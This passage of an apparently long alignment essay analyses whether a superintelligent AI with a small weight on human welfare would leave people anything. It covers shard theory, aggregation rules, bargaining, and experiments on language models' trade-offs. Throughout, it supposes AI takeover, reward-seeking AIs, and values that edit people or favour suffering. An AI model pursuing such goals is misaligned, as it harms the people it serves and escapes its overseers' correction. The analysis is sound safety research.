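Baker leaves open whether an agent in several contexts at once should add these numbers or multiply them. The choice can decide which shard wins. Suppose there is a mirror in the room and a doughnut in each of two adjacent rooms. Adding gives the thinness shard 12 and the doughnut shard 11, while multiplying gives the doughnut shard 25 and the thinness shard 10. (Baker suspects that a second doughnut should count for less than the first, which would change the numbers again.)

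Even in this small model, neither shard has a single strength, and Turner suspects the same is true of values generally. A weight of 0.01 could therefore describe an AI whose concern for people slightly influences every decision, or one whose concern for people completely controls one decision in a hundred and has no effect on the rest.

In the second AI, people's share depends on how often the human-welfare shard is active and how many resources are being allocated when it is. If those decisions covered a hundredth of all resources, people would get a share of 0.01. But a shard that training formed through contact with people may be active only near them, as the approval shard is in the diamond story, and almost all of the universe's resources are far from people. If the human-welfare shard controlled only decisions about Earth, its share would be tiny, but it would include nearly everything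 people need.

A decision can affect people without resembling the situations that activate the shard. An AI might kill everyone on Earth by setting a production target for factories, or by deciding how much sunlight to collect, without ever thinking about people.

An AI can also influence which contexts it encounters. One of Chan's nine theses is that the more agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically in every context, eventually take control. A shard for being healthy might steer someone away from a candy store, so the candy shard never activates. Without the rewards that would have maintained it, the candy shard loses influence over time. A dominant shard could weaken concern for people in the same way, for instance by delegating important decisions to copies of the AI that never interact with people.

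Chan illustrates this with an agent that follows one shard at a time, chosen by applying softmax to the shards' strengths. If the human-welfare shard starts with a 1% chance of being chosen, and training adds 1 to only the dominant shard's strength, that chance falls to 0.37%. After five such additions it is about 0.007%. Chan expects AIs to become more coherent over time but is unsure how. The process might look like a power grab, or the shards might merge and reconcile their differences. People would much prefer a merger, since it might leave them something.

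### What survives the handshake

When an AI adopts a utility function, it is choosing among plans by whatever rule its shards already follow. If the AI adds up linear bids, the function with the highest total gives people nothing. If shards can block plans, the AI might settle on a function that guarantees each shard a share of the resources.

If each shard controls behavior in its own context, the result depends on which shards are active when the AI reflects on its own design. Turner specifies that the handshake takes place among the shards active at the time. An AI studying its own code with nobody around might have no active concern for people, and the agreement would then leave people out.

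Lang interprets the handshake as a bargain. The shards divide up the future according to each one's chance of winning an open conflict, and from then on the AI acts as a coherent utility maximizer. If the human-welfare shard had a 1% chance of winning, people would get 1% of the future. But a maximizer will keep to that division only if its utility function has a suitable shape, such as a sum of logarithms. Lang doesn't derive the shape, and he considers that this part of the theory goes far beyond what the formal work and evidence support.

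Wei Dai asked Turner whether an AI made of shards would eventually become an expected utility maximizer. Turner thought many would, but called this a "somewhat mild statement", because the AI would construct the utility function to judge its own decisions. He imagined an AI that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog shard makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it ends up with fewer dogs and diamonds than it could have had. Both shards would favour a policy without the daydreams, but not a utility function that foreseeably led the AI to fill half the universe with tiny dog-like patterns and the other half with diamond-like ones. Turner expects any function the shards choose to "add up to normalcy", at least as far as they can foresee its effects.

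Dai wasn't convinced that this would make such AIs safe. The shards might choose a bad function by mistake, or competition might force the AI to become a maximizer before it was ready. The function might also suit the AI but not people, unless the AI's shards matched human ones in their relative influence as well as their content.

That last worry is the most serious for a value with a small weight. Turner's test of normalcy is whether a function's results look acceptable to the AI's existing shards. The human-welfare shard would bid strongly against a world without people, but the dominant shard would bid strongly for it, so an AI that adds their bids could find that world acceptable.

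Richard Ngo complained that shard theory's advocates were so determined to rebut the view of AIs as utility maximizers that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from shards. Turner replied that he had addressed it in the diamond story and in his exchange with Dai. He said he had burned out before getting past introductory material and then turned to experiments, including one on a maze-solving network. He has acknowledged that the reflection process needs more serious work, such as "a mathematical theory of value coalitions".

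### How weak shards disappear

A shard can benefit from the handshake only if it still exists when the handshake happens. The aversion to spiders in Turner's example is active only when a spider is present, so it has little influence when he decides to book the therapy that removes it. If an AI's concern for people were active only around people, it would have just as little influence when the AI decided, away from people, which of its values to keep.

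Turner thinks a shard generally lasts only if it is active in many contexts, including while the AI reflects. If training produces a desired value only very weakly, he suspects the shard for that value might not connect to the AI's planning, or might not form at all. The AI would then behave as if the value had a weight of zero, even though developers had rewarded it many times for the right behaviour.

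The same process can remove harmful values. Turner imagines a considerate man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself, he stays away from the house and tries to get rid of the impulse. Whether an AI's reflection is good for people depends on which of its values guide its decisions at the time.

Soares doubts that anyone can predict the outcome from how strong the values seem beforehand. He gives the example of a person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. After reflection, the person might side with the unease. This is mildly hopeful for a weak concern for people, which could gain influence through reflection. It also means that we can infer little about a value's eventual weight from a weight of 0.01 in an AI's present behaviour.

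Turner replied that loudness is at least some evidence, and that the example involves an unusual kind of conflict. Hostility to outsiders directly opposes kindness, so removing it serves the shards that favour kindness. A shard for making staples and a shard for making diamonds only compete for energy and materials, and he expects them to reach a compromise. By this reasoning, human welfare is relatively safe from removal, since people's suffering does not in itself increase the dominant term. But a weighted-sum maximizer can keep a value and still give it no resources.

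Soares objected more broadly that the training in Turner's story would not produce a clean value for diamonds. The AI might instead value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style or being near diamonds. The tasks that made it intelligent would also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. He thought that after reflecting on this mixture, the AI would probably fill the universe with something other than diamonds.

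Turner answered that an AI whose decisions depended mainly on diamonds would reject any utility function that led to fewer diamonds. He added that he had never claimed to be building a pure diamond maximizer, an aim he considers unnatural and extremely hard to achieve. His answer is reasonable for a dominant value, because a function that leaves out diamonds would lose the largest bid. A minor value has much less protection, because a function that leaves out people would lose a bid of only 0.01, which other advantages could easily outweigh.

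### Timing and luck

The weight of human welfare at the handshake also depends on when the handshake happens, an issue Charlie Steiner raised in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*. If an AI becomes reflective too early, it may lock in simple goals that its developers didn't intend, but if it becomes reflective too late, it may already have learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Suppose that early training consists mostly of conversations and gives human welfare a weight of 0.05, and that a long series of engineering tasks then reduces it to 0.01. An AI that settled its values after the conversations would give human welfare five times as much weight as one that settled them after the engineering tasks.

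The difficulty of the tasks matters too. Steiner compares training on overly difficult tasks to teaching someone chess by having them repeatedly play Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and rewarding them for each piece they capture. They would learn to win pieces in the short term but not to win games.

Turner replied that he had raised most of these questions himself, and that values might form so robustly that the obvious approaches would work, though nobody could be confident of this in advance. Steiner answered that robustness always means robustness to particular variations. He said that developers without a good way of thinking about the problem would make many important choices, each of which would reduce the chance of success. A supporter of shard theory objected to lock-in, saying that he was a reflective agent and still changed his moral views. Steiner explained that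 by lock-in he meant whatever stops an AI from sliding into maximizing its reward, much as people avoid heroin because they know how strongly it would affect them.

Chan doubts that developers could reliably control the outcome in practice. He trained four small networks on the same arithmetic task, with the same data and settings but different random starting points. The networks solved it using different sets of internal frequencies. Three used four frequencies, and one used three. Arithmetic isn't a value, but if an AI's concern for people varied as much between training runs, two AIs trained the same way could fall on opposite sides of the threshold for giving people any resources.

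### Shards in AIs that reason in words

Many recent AIs write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. In March 2026, the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* revisited shard theory on the grounds that these steps give an imperfect but useful view of how models make decisions. For example, if a model's written reasoning never mentions people when it plans a factory or a power plant, that is some evidence that its concern for them is inactive in that context.

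One participant thought that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, since they aren't maximizers and don't treat reward as their goal. But the participant expected both to change by default as models became more intelligent and reflective, and considered the theory dangerously incomplete for that reason. Chan had earlier raised the concern that as training covers more kinds of tasks, fewer simple goals match the reward in all of them, so training increasingly favours AIs that aim at the reward itself. A desire for reward might then dominate an AI's values, and what people got would depend partly on how much of the universe the AI could use to secure that reward.

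Another participant asked whether shard theory describes only an intermediate stage or still holds after the more agentic shards take control. In Turner's diamond story, the separate shards last only until the AI adopts a single utility function. A human-welfare shard that had influenced thousands of decisions during training would then matter only through whatever value that function assigned to people.

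## What experiments show about how trained systems trade values off

Shard theory doesn't specify how an AI's values combine into a choice. The candidate rules predict different choices, so an experimenter can tell some of them apart by observing the AI's choices. One way is to vary how much of everything else the AI has to give up for each unit of a minor value.

In the opening example, a linear weighted sum gives people nothing until a unit of resources does 99 times as much for them as for the dominant term, and everything after that. Proportional bargaining and a sum of logarithms both keep people's share at 0.01 regardless of that ratio, and only choices between lotteries can distinguish the two models.

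| Test | Linear weighted sum | Sum of logarithms | Proportional bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people gets cheaper | Share jumps from 0 to 1 | Share stays at 0.01 | Share stays at 0.01 |
| A certain 0.01 for people, or a coin toss between 0.002 and 0.018 | Indifferent | Takes the certain 0.01 | Indifferent |
| A lottery for a prize that only one value can have | Never better than both results | Never better than both results | Can be better than either result |

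The last row is the clearest test for bargaining, because no expected utility maximizer strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes, no matter how its scores curve.

A smooth response to changing exchange rates rules out only a linear weighted sum, because a weighted sum with moderately diminishing returns also responds smoothly. If one value has a small weight, a linear maximizer switches to it only at an extreme exchange rate. For a weight of 0.01, an experimenter has to offer rates on both sides of 99 to 1 to observe the switch.

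### The price test on people

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran the price test on 176 economics students. (Choices that maximize a single well-behaved utility function must satisfy GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference.) Each student made eight or eleven decisions about how to divide 40 to 100 tokens with an anonymous partner. A token could be worth more points to one of them than to the other, so the student gave up between a quarter of a point and four points for each point the partner received. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision.

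Nearly all the students chose consistently, but they followed different rules. About 43% fitted one of three types exactly, and Andreoni and Miller assigned each of the others to the nearest type.

| Type | Response to the price of giving | Exact fits | With near fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Keeps everything at every price | 22.7% | 47.2% |
| Equal payoffs | Spends more on giving as it gets dearer, to keep the payoffs equal | 14.2% | 30.4% |
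| Highest total | Gives everything at prices below 1 and nothing above | 6.2% | 22.4% |

The eleven students in the last row behaved as linear weighted-sum maximizers with equal weights. Such a maximizer is indifferent at a price of exactly 1, where six of the students kept everything and three split the tokens evenly.

None of the exact types gives the partner a constant share above zero. For people who only nearly fit a type, Andreoni and Miller estimated a curvature parameter that is 1 for a linear sum, 0 for constant shares and strongly negative for equal payoffs. This parameter equals 1 − g in the earlier formula for diminishing returns. The estimates were 0.62 for people who were nearly selfish, 0.67 for those who nearly maximized the total payoff and −0.35 for those who nearly equalized payoffs. In all three groups, a formula that let the curvature vary fitted better than one that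 fixed the shares.

Averages would have hidden most of the differences between students. With 75 tokens to divide, students passed on an average of 21% when they had to give up two points for each point the recipient got, and 30% when they had to give up half a point. The average changed only modestly, although some students went from passing on nothing to passing on everything.

The choices of the 40 perfectly selfish students are also harder to interpret than they look. At best, most of them could give their partner three points for each point they gave up. A linear maximizer who valued the partner's points a quarter as much as their own would have kept everything, just like someone who didn't care about the partner at all.

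The experiment shows that agents with stable preferences can follow quite different rules, so neither model should be the default assumption for a superintelligence. The experiment provides no evidence about what AIs value.

### The price test on language models

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, divide 25 budgets of 100 points between itself and another person, and repeated the series 100 times. The model weighted the other person almost as heavily as itself (0.488 against 0.512), while people in a parallel experiment gave the other person a weight of only 0.265. The curvature was 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and 0.33 for people. These estimates imply the following shares of spending on the other person.

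| Price of giving | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 23% |
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 30% | 13% |

GPT-3.5 was about halfway between constant shares and a linear sum. At that curvature and equal prices, a value with a weight of 0.01 would get a share of about 0.00007. That is much less than its weight, but 70,000 times the one-billionth share that might keep people alive. The figure is very uncertain because it applies a curve fitted to divisions of 100 points to the resources of the universe.

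The pattern also depended on how the question was asked. Chen and colleagues score consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means that some utility function explains every choice. GPT-3.5 scored 0.997 when the prompt gave prices as units per point, but 0.698 when it gave the same prices as points per unit. When the model had to pick from a list of eleven divisions, it scored 0.871 and chose all-or-nothing divisions much more often. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may be relying on phrases that are common in text about dividing things, such as "50-50 split". A superintelligence would presumably notice that two wordings described the same budget. It would then have to decide which of its conflicting answers to keep, and the experiment doesn't show which it would choose.

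Two studies report different preferences in newer models, but both findings can be true because the studies posed different problems. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Modig and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models prefer equal splits when one player divides a sum with another. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models mostly choose allocations on the Pareto frontier, even when the payoffs are very unequal, and rarely equalize payoffs, whereas people are more willing to give up efficiency. If a dollar is worth the same to both players, an equal split is efficient, and a linear maximizer with equal weights ranks it as highly as any other division of the full sum. In the second study, equal payoffs were inefficient in all but one of the problems. Weighted sums and Nash bargains both select allocations on the Pareto frontier, so neither result favours one over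 the other as an account of what a more capable AI would do.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, varied the size of the sum instead of the price. Only five of their ten models offered more when the other player could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Leaving both with nothing is the disagreement point, and it apparently didn't affect the other five models' offers. This is weak evidence about bargaining among a model's own values, which may not resemble a game between players. A superintelligence would also be unlikely to overlook a threat of rejection.

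### Different weights in different settings

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of whether the weights a model gives its values stay the same from one setting to another. It tested three open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model first answered 15 sets of choice questions about money for itself, money for others and the environment, including budgets like Andreoni and Miller's. It then played three games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner whose strategy it knew. In one game, each token contributed returned less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined. Another game involved a shared risk of loss, and the third involved a resource that the players could exhaust.

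Abels and colleagues estimated the weight each model gave to each outcome, allowing for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating moves, and random mistakes. When not told what to care about, all three models gave their partner's payoff about the same weight as their own in the choice questions. In every game, however, the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. The weight on the environment also fell, in some cases to almost nothing.

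Weights fitted to the models' answers to the choice questions consistently underestimated how much money the models would take for themselves in the games. The models may treat a game as something to win, or the questions may prompt them to describe how a considerate person would choose. Weights fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others, so the models' behavior was somewhat consistent across games.

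Instructions narrowed the gap but did not close it. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas with different priorities. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.985 in the game of shared risk, but 0.423 in the game with an exhaustible resource.

The utility formula used in these experiments is a linear weighted sum that includes a term for the gap between the players' payoffs. The experiments can therefore estimate the models' weights, but they cannot test whether the models follow a different rule. They do raise a doubt about the second premise of the hopeful argument. If a model gives concern for others one weight when it answers questions and another when it acts, nobody can say which weight would remain after the model reflected on its values. Under a linear sum, the difference could determine whether people get anything.

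### Whether a model's choices fit one utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a single ranking behind a model's choices. They wrote 500 descriptions of states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. These functions predicted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

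We can't tell from a good fit which rule produced the ranking. Nash bargaining can also rank outcomes that involve no uncertainty without producing cycles, so a model that used it internally could pass the same test.

Mazeika and colleagues also ran a lottery test, which bears more directly on how models combine their values. They compared each model's utility for a lottery with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The gap shrank as models became more capable. This counts somewhat against bargaining and fits the view that capable agents become expected utility maximizers. But their example of a lottery, an even chance of $100 or nothing, involves only money, and a Nash bargainer also ranks such lotteries by expected utility. Detecting a bargainer would require lotteries that set one of the model's values against another.

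Researchers also asked models about quantities, such as numbers of lives in different countries, and found that a model's utility often rose with the logarithm of the quantity. If human welfare had a hundredth of the total weight, a superintelligence that added up utilities of this kind would give it a hundredth of the resources. However, each outcome in these comparisons contained only one kind of good, so the answers don't show how a model combines two goods when it can have some of each.

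The researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse than smaller ones to reversals of their strong preferences. An AI with this tendency would try to protect its dominant values when it reflected on them and revised itself. It would protect a weak concern for people less, because the aversion grows with the strength of the preference.

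Researchers disagree about how stable any of these preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries using two answer scales. It again valued the countries unequally on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way or the other, but it chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

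Khan and colleagues found similar instability in survey answers from five leading models. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

Neither scale is enough to establish what GPT-4o values, because a forced choice can make a trivial leaning look like a preference and a neutral option can hide a preference that is real but small. The leanings that a five-point scale hides could matter a great deal in a superintelligence that maximized a linear sum, since even a tiny difference in weighted value would determine where all its resources went.

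Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar mix of order and instability in twelve models. The models chose between investments with different expected returns and risks, answering with a single letter. For the open models, Buchanan and Foster also read the internal scores behind each answer to measure how strongly the model preferred an option. Every model was risk-averse, and its rankings were almost perfectly transitive.

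The models ranked options in a fairly stable order, but the strength of their preferences was unstable. Moving an option to another place in the list could change the value a model attached to it. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than the other two could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two.

Diminishing returns would produce risk aversion, so this result slightly improves the outlook for minor values. However, these lotteries again involved only money and could not detect bargaining. The instability is a bigger problem for predictions about a superintelligence, because a weight measures the strength of a preference. Knowing that an AI ranks its dominant term above human welfare doesn't tell us whether the ratio of their weights is 2 to 1 or a million to 1.

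### Conflicts between written principles

Another way to study trade-offs is through the documents in which developers tell models how to handle competing values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Zhang and colleagues collected answers from twelve models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value.

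The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models favoured emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency.

When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all five OpenAI models in the study refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some compromised by also suggesting safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused. The compromise serves both safety and helpfulness, so a weighted-sum maximizer has as much reason to choose it as a bargainer does.

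To tell the weighted-sum and bargaining rules apart, an experimenter would have to increase, step by step, how much of one value a model must give up to satisfy the other, and see whether its answers shifted gradually or flipped. Zhang and colleagues rewrote requests so that the user leaned toward one value or the other, which changes the pressure on a model but doesn't set a measurable tradeoff between the values.

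OpenAI trained its five models to follow the same published specification, yet they strongly disagreed on 26,295 requests after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Where they disagreed most, a majority of three AI judges found fault with all five answers in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Part of the problem was that the specification requires models both to assume good intentions and to avoid enabling harm. A superintelligence trained to follow a specification that put human welfare first could still give welfare a different weight, because the text leaves so many trade-offs open.

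### The rule in training and the rule the system learns

Engineers sometimes choose an aggregation rule themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built agents that divide their credence between moral theories and face versions of the trolley problem in a simple grid world. One design, Nash voting, trains a policy for each theory to allocate a limited supply of votes. It is named after Nash's equilibrium, in which no voter can do better by changing its strategy alone, rather than his bargaining solution. Another design, variance voting, uses variance to put the theories' scores on a common scale, then adds them up. Nash voting could miss compromises and was insensitive to how much was at stake for a theory, and these flaws were part of the case for variance voting.

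The voting rule is part of these agents and still selects their actions after training. A superintelligence built this way would start with a known rule, although it might replace that rule on reflection.

More often, the rule applies only during training. In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon and colleagues (2022) train one network on several tasks and treat each parameter update as a Nash bargain between the tasks. Each task has a gradient, the direction of change that would improve it fastest, and the disagreement point is no update. The chosen update is a sum of the gradients, each weighted by 1 divided by that task's gain from the update. Suppose two tasks have perpendicular gradients, one 100 times as long as the other. A plain sum moves the network 100 times as far along the longer gradient, while the bargain moves it equally far along both.

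Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, train a language model to be both helpful and harmless. They estimate the probability that an answer beats a reference answer for helpfulness and for harmlessness, then add the logarithms of the two probabilities, which ranks answers by the product of the probabilities. An answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a product of 0.09, while one with 0.5 on both has 0.25, so training favours the balanced answer. Adding the probabilities directly would give both answers the same score.

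Neither method gives the finished system a bargaining procedure or a sum of logarithms to apply to its own values. Training only selects for behaviour that scored well on the tasks it contained, and different rules can produce the same behaviour there. Suppose designers reward an AI with the sum of the logarithms of human welfare and profit, and a dollar does equally much for each in every training task. The best answer is always an even split. An AI could learn to give it in several ways:

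- It always spends half its budget on each.
- It always makes the two scores equal.
- It maximizes a plain sum and splits the money evenly when there is a tie.

If it later takes twice as many resources to give people the same help, the first AI still spends half its budget on them, the second spends two thirds and the third spends nothing.

After his early work on shard theory, Turner studied a maze-solving network that had learned something other than its reward. Training rewarded the network only for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that the network had learned several goals that depended on context. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

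This was early evidence that one network can contain more than one goal, as shard theory predicts. It is weaker evidence of how goals would share resources, because the network can only be in one place at a time and has nothing to divide. The network also has just 3.5 million parameters and five possible moves, so it cannot reflect on the conflict.

Training can nevertheless install a chosen attitude precisely, at least for the kind of choice it targets. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model toward preset levels of risk aversion, and its investment choices closely matched the targets. Developers might one day use the same method to give an AI steeply diminishing returns, which would increase the share of resources that a value with a small weight receives. But the experiment did not give the model a chance to reconsider its new caution. A superintelligence might view an installed aversion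 to risk much as Turner imagined viewing his fear of spiders, and remove it.

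## Whether a partly aligned AI has a separate value for human welfare

Every share calculated so far assumes that the AI has a term for human welfare that is correct in content and distinct from everything else it wants. If training produces a different value instead, that value may still receive a hundredth of the universe, but those resources may not benefit people.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a value other than human welfare. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that "partly aligned" can describe two kinds of AI. An AI might have learned all human values correctly but give them little weight, so that people benefit once its stronger values are saturated. Or it might have only a few humanlike values. They also argue that kind behaviour 95% of the time doesn't show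 that an AI is 95% kind, because many motives could produce that behaviour, and most of them would not lead a superintelligence to leave people anything worth having.

One of their examples is an AI with drives that resemble curiosity and conservation, which observers might call humane. If it became a superintelligence, the AI might spend vast resources on its own strange kind of curiosity and preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself. Similarly, many people who love nature would remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony if they could.

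Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that cares slightly about "free people getting what they want", among a vast number of other things, and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. They illustrate some possible outcomes without predicting any of them. The AI might grant every wish within some energy budget, without safeguards, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's spite along with their love, hold them forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them.

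These examples show that concern for people can go wrong in many ways, but not how likely it is to do so. The wish-granting AI is also an unusual case. An AI that wanted people in general to get what they want would refuse a wish for everyone's death, because granting it would frustrate billions of other wishes. The disaster requires an AI that values granting each wish, rather than people getting what they want overall. Training could produce such an AI, perhaps by rewarding a model on each request for doing what that user asked.

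Whether the AI would edit people depends on what its other values are about. Suppose it maximizes a weighted sum with the usual weights, 0.01 on a satiable human-welfare term and 0.99 on the dominant term. If people matter to the dominant term only because they use resources, changing them could save at most about a billionth of the total, so the AI would reject any change that lowered the human-welfare score by more than about a ten-millionth. But if part of the dominant term concerns what people are like, they are far less protected. A change that raised the dominant term's score by 0.001 would go ahead unless it lowered the human-welfare score by about a tenth. An AI trained on human writing and rewarded for its dealings with people could easily have other values about people.

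### How exact a value has to be

Turner argues in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022) that a value can guide decisions well without being exact. He describes two students. One cares slightly more about grades and practises test-taking tricks, while the other cares slightly more about learning and forgets some quizzes while reading extra physics books. Both care about school, and both will probably get good grades and learn a lot. This tolerance has limits, since someone whose concept of candy had been swapped for that of a flower would eat flowers.

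Turner attributes much of the worry about inexact values to picturing an AI that searches for whatever plan an imperfect evaluator will rate highest. Such a search tends to find plans that exploit the evaluator's mistakes. He compares a child who cares whether his mother thinks he is working hard with a child who cares about working hard. Only the first child has a reason to fool her. Likewise, an AI that valued diamonds would avoid plans that tricked it into believing it had made diamonds, because those plans would produce fewer diamonds.

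That is a good answer to the fear that an AI will fool itself about whether it has satisfied its values, but it doesn't help people if the AI values the wrong thing. An AI that values edited people will also avoid fooling itself, and it will produce edited people. The two students do well in both grades and learning because the two usually go together at school, but a superintelligence could give perfect grades to students who had learned nothing. In his 2022 exchange with the critic, Turner accepted that the outcome for people might be sensitive to many details of an AI's kindness, and that getting those details right might be very hard.

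The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), replies to the book directly. Part of the dispute is about "value fragility", roughly the idea that a future optimized for slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless to people. Carlsmith treats several claims separately that often pass under this name:

- Extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals leads to a nearly worthless world. He accepts this for the sake of argument, though he has yet to see the theory behind it worked out rigorously.
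- AIs are a special case. The standard arguments also imply that one person's ideal world would be nearly worthless to another person. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who finds this implausible should ask what is different about AIs. (One answer is that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another.)
- AI values would stay different from human ones after reflection. He leaves this open, and doubts that the characters of current AIs are clearly far outside the human range.
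- Slight errors in an AI's motives for refusing to seize power would be just as disastrous. He thinks this is probably false.

He explains his doubt about the last claim by imagining an AI that has learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If the AI uses schmonesty only to rule out actions, the concept needs to classify correctly just the cases the AI actually encounters. Similarly, an image classifier can recognize unfamiliar cats even if a search for the image it rates most catlike would turn up something bizarre. An AI with motives like these might never take over, in which case it would not be in a position to divide the universe's resources.

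Carlsmith makes an exception to the fragility claim for an AI that takes over but puts "non-trivial weight on something exactly right". This is the first premise of the hopeful argument, with the added explicit condition that the value be accurate. Whether a weight is trivial depends on the aggregation rule. Carlsmith also makes an exception for values that include some concern for how things go by other agents' standards, but he is sympathetic to the worry that this concern must be almost exactly right too.

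When Christiano defends small kindnesses in his comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he disputes only the claim that an AI would care so little about people that it "just kills them all". He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. An AI could also care enough about people to keep them alive and still modify them.

### One percent each for welfare, a distortion and cruelty

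Suppose an AI gives a weight of 0.01 to each of three values: human welfare, a distorted version of it that favours people edited to be placid and easily pleased, and a hostile value that favours suffering. A fourth, dominant value has the remaining 0.97. Suppose also that returns are constant, each value has its own use for resources, bargaining power equals weight, and no value gets anything without an agreement.

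| Value | Weight | Linear sum | Proportional bargain | Bargain if suffering also lowers the human-welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Distorted version | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hostile value | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Dominant term | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The equal weights are invented, but Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to take the hostile value seriously. If an AI picked up preferences from whatever its training text mentioned, whether or not people spoke of it fondly, it would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven.

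Under the linear sum, the distorted and hostile values get no resources and so do no harm, but people get no resources either. Under the proportional bargain, a hundredth of the universe goes to people living well and another hundredth goes to suffering. A hundredth of the Milky Way alone is at least a billion stars. Someone who saw no value in the edited lives, and who thought suffering mattered more than an equal amount of happiness, would rank this world below an empty one. Bargaining is attractive because it provides for weak values, but it does so whatever those values favour.

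In the last column, the human-welfare score is x − y, where x is people's share of resources and y is the share spent on suffering, so each unit spent on suffering cancels the good done by one unit spent on people. Each unit of suffering therefore takes up two units of resources, one to produce it and one to make up the loss to human welfare, and the hostile value's hundredth produces only half as much suffering. If suffering counted 99 times as heavily as happiness, it would get 0.0001 of the universe and people would get 0.0199. In the Milky Way, suffering's share would still be at least ten million stars.

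A human-welfare term that counted only good lives would bring no such reduction. The reduction also depends on the disagreement point. If each value would control its own hundredth without a deal, as in the market version of the moral parliament, the hostile value keeps its full 0.01. It favours only suffering, so the other values have nothing to offer it in exchange.

A weighted sum is less safe when the hostile value is satiable, because even a small weight on that value can then lead the AI to harm people, under the same conditions that let a small weight on human welfare protect them. Suppose a billionth of all resources would satisfy the hostile value, raising its score from 0 to 1, but would lower the human-welfare score from 1 to −1. If both weights are 0.01, satisfying the hostile value lowers the total by 0.01, so the AI permits no suffering. If the hostile value's weight were 0.03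 and the human-welfare weight stayed at 0.01, the total would rise by 0.01 and the AI would satisfy the hostile value.

The distorted version can also conflict with human welfare over how the AI treats the same people, since nobody can be both edited and left alone. Suppose human welfare scores 1 if everyone stays as they are and 0.2 if the AI edits everyone, while the distorted version scores 0.6 and 1 in those cases, and both score 0 if everyone dies. At equal weights, the AI leaves everyone as they are under both rules. If the distorted version has three times the weight, the AI edits everyone under the weighted sum and about 56% of people under the bargain.

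A hostile value is probably much less likely than a distorted one. *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes fates worse than death as much less likely than extinction, because most simple goals would only lead an AI to kill people. Its main concern is that an AI that represents human values exactly is close in design to one that minimizes them. A single sign error could turn one into the other, and anyone trying to extort such an AI would know what to threaten. Arbital therefore advises against giving early AIs a complete description of human values, especially of the things people consider worse than death.

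This is a problem for the hopeful argument, which relies on an accurate human-welfare term. If that term had the wrong sign in the opening example, the outcome under a linear sum would be the same. Under a proportional bargain, the AI would use a hundredth of its resources to cause suffering instead of to benefit people.

### Values that depend on one another

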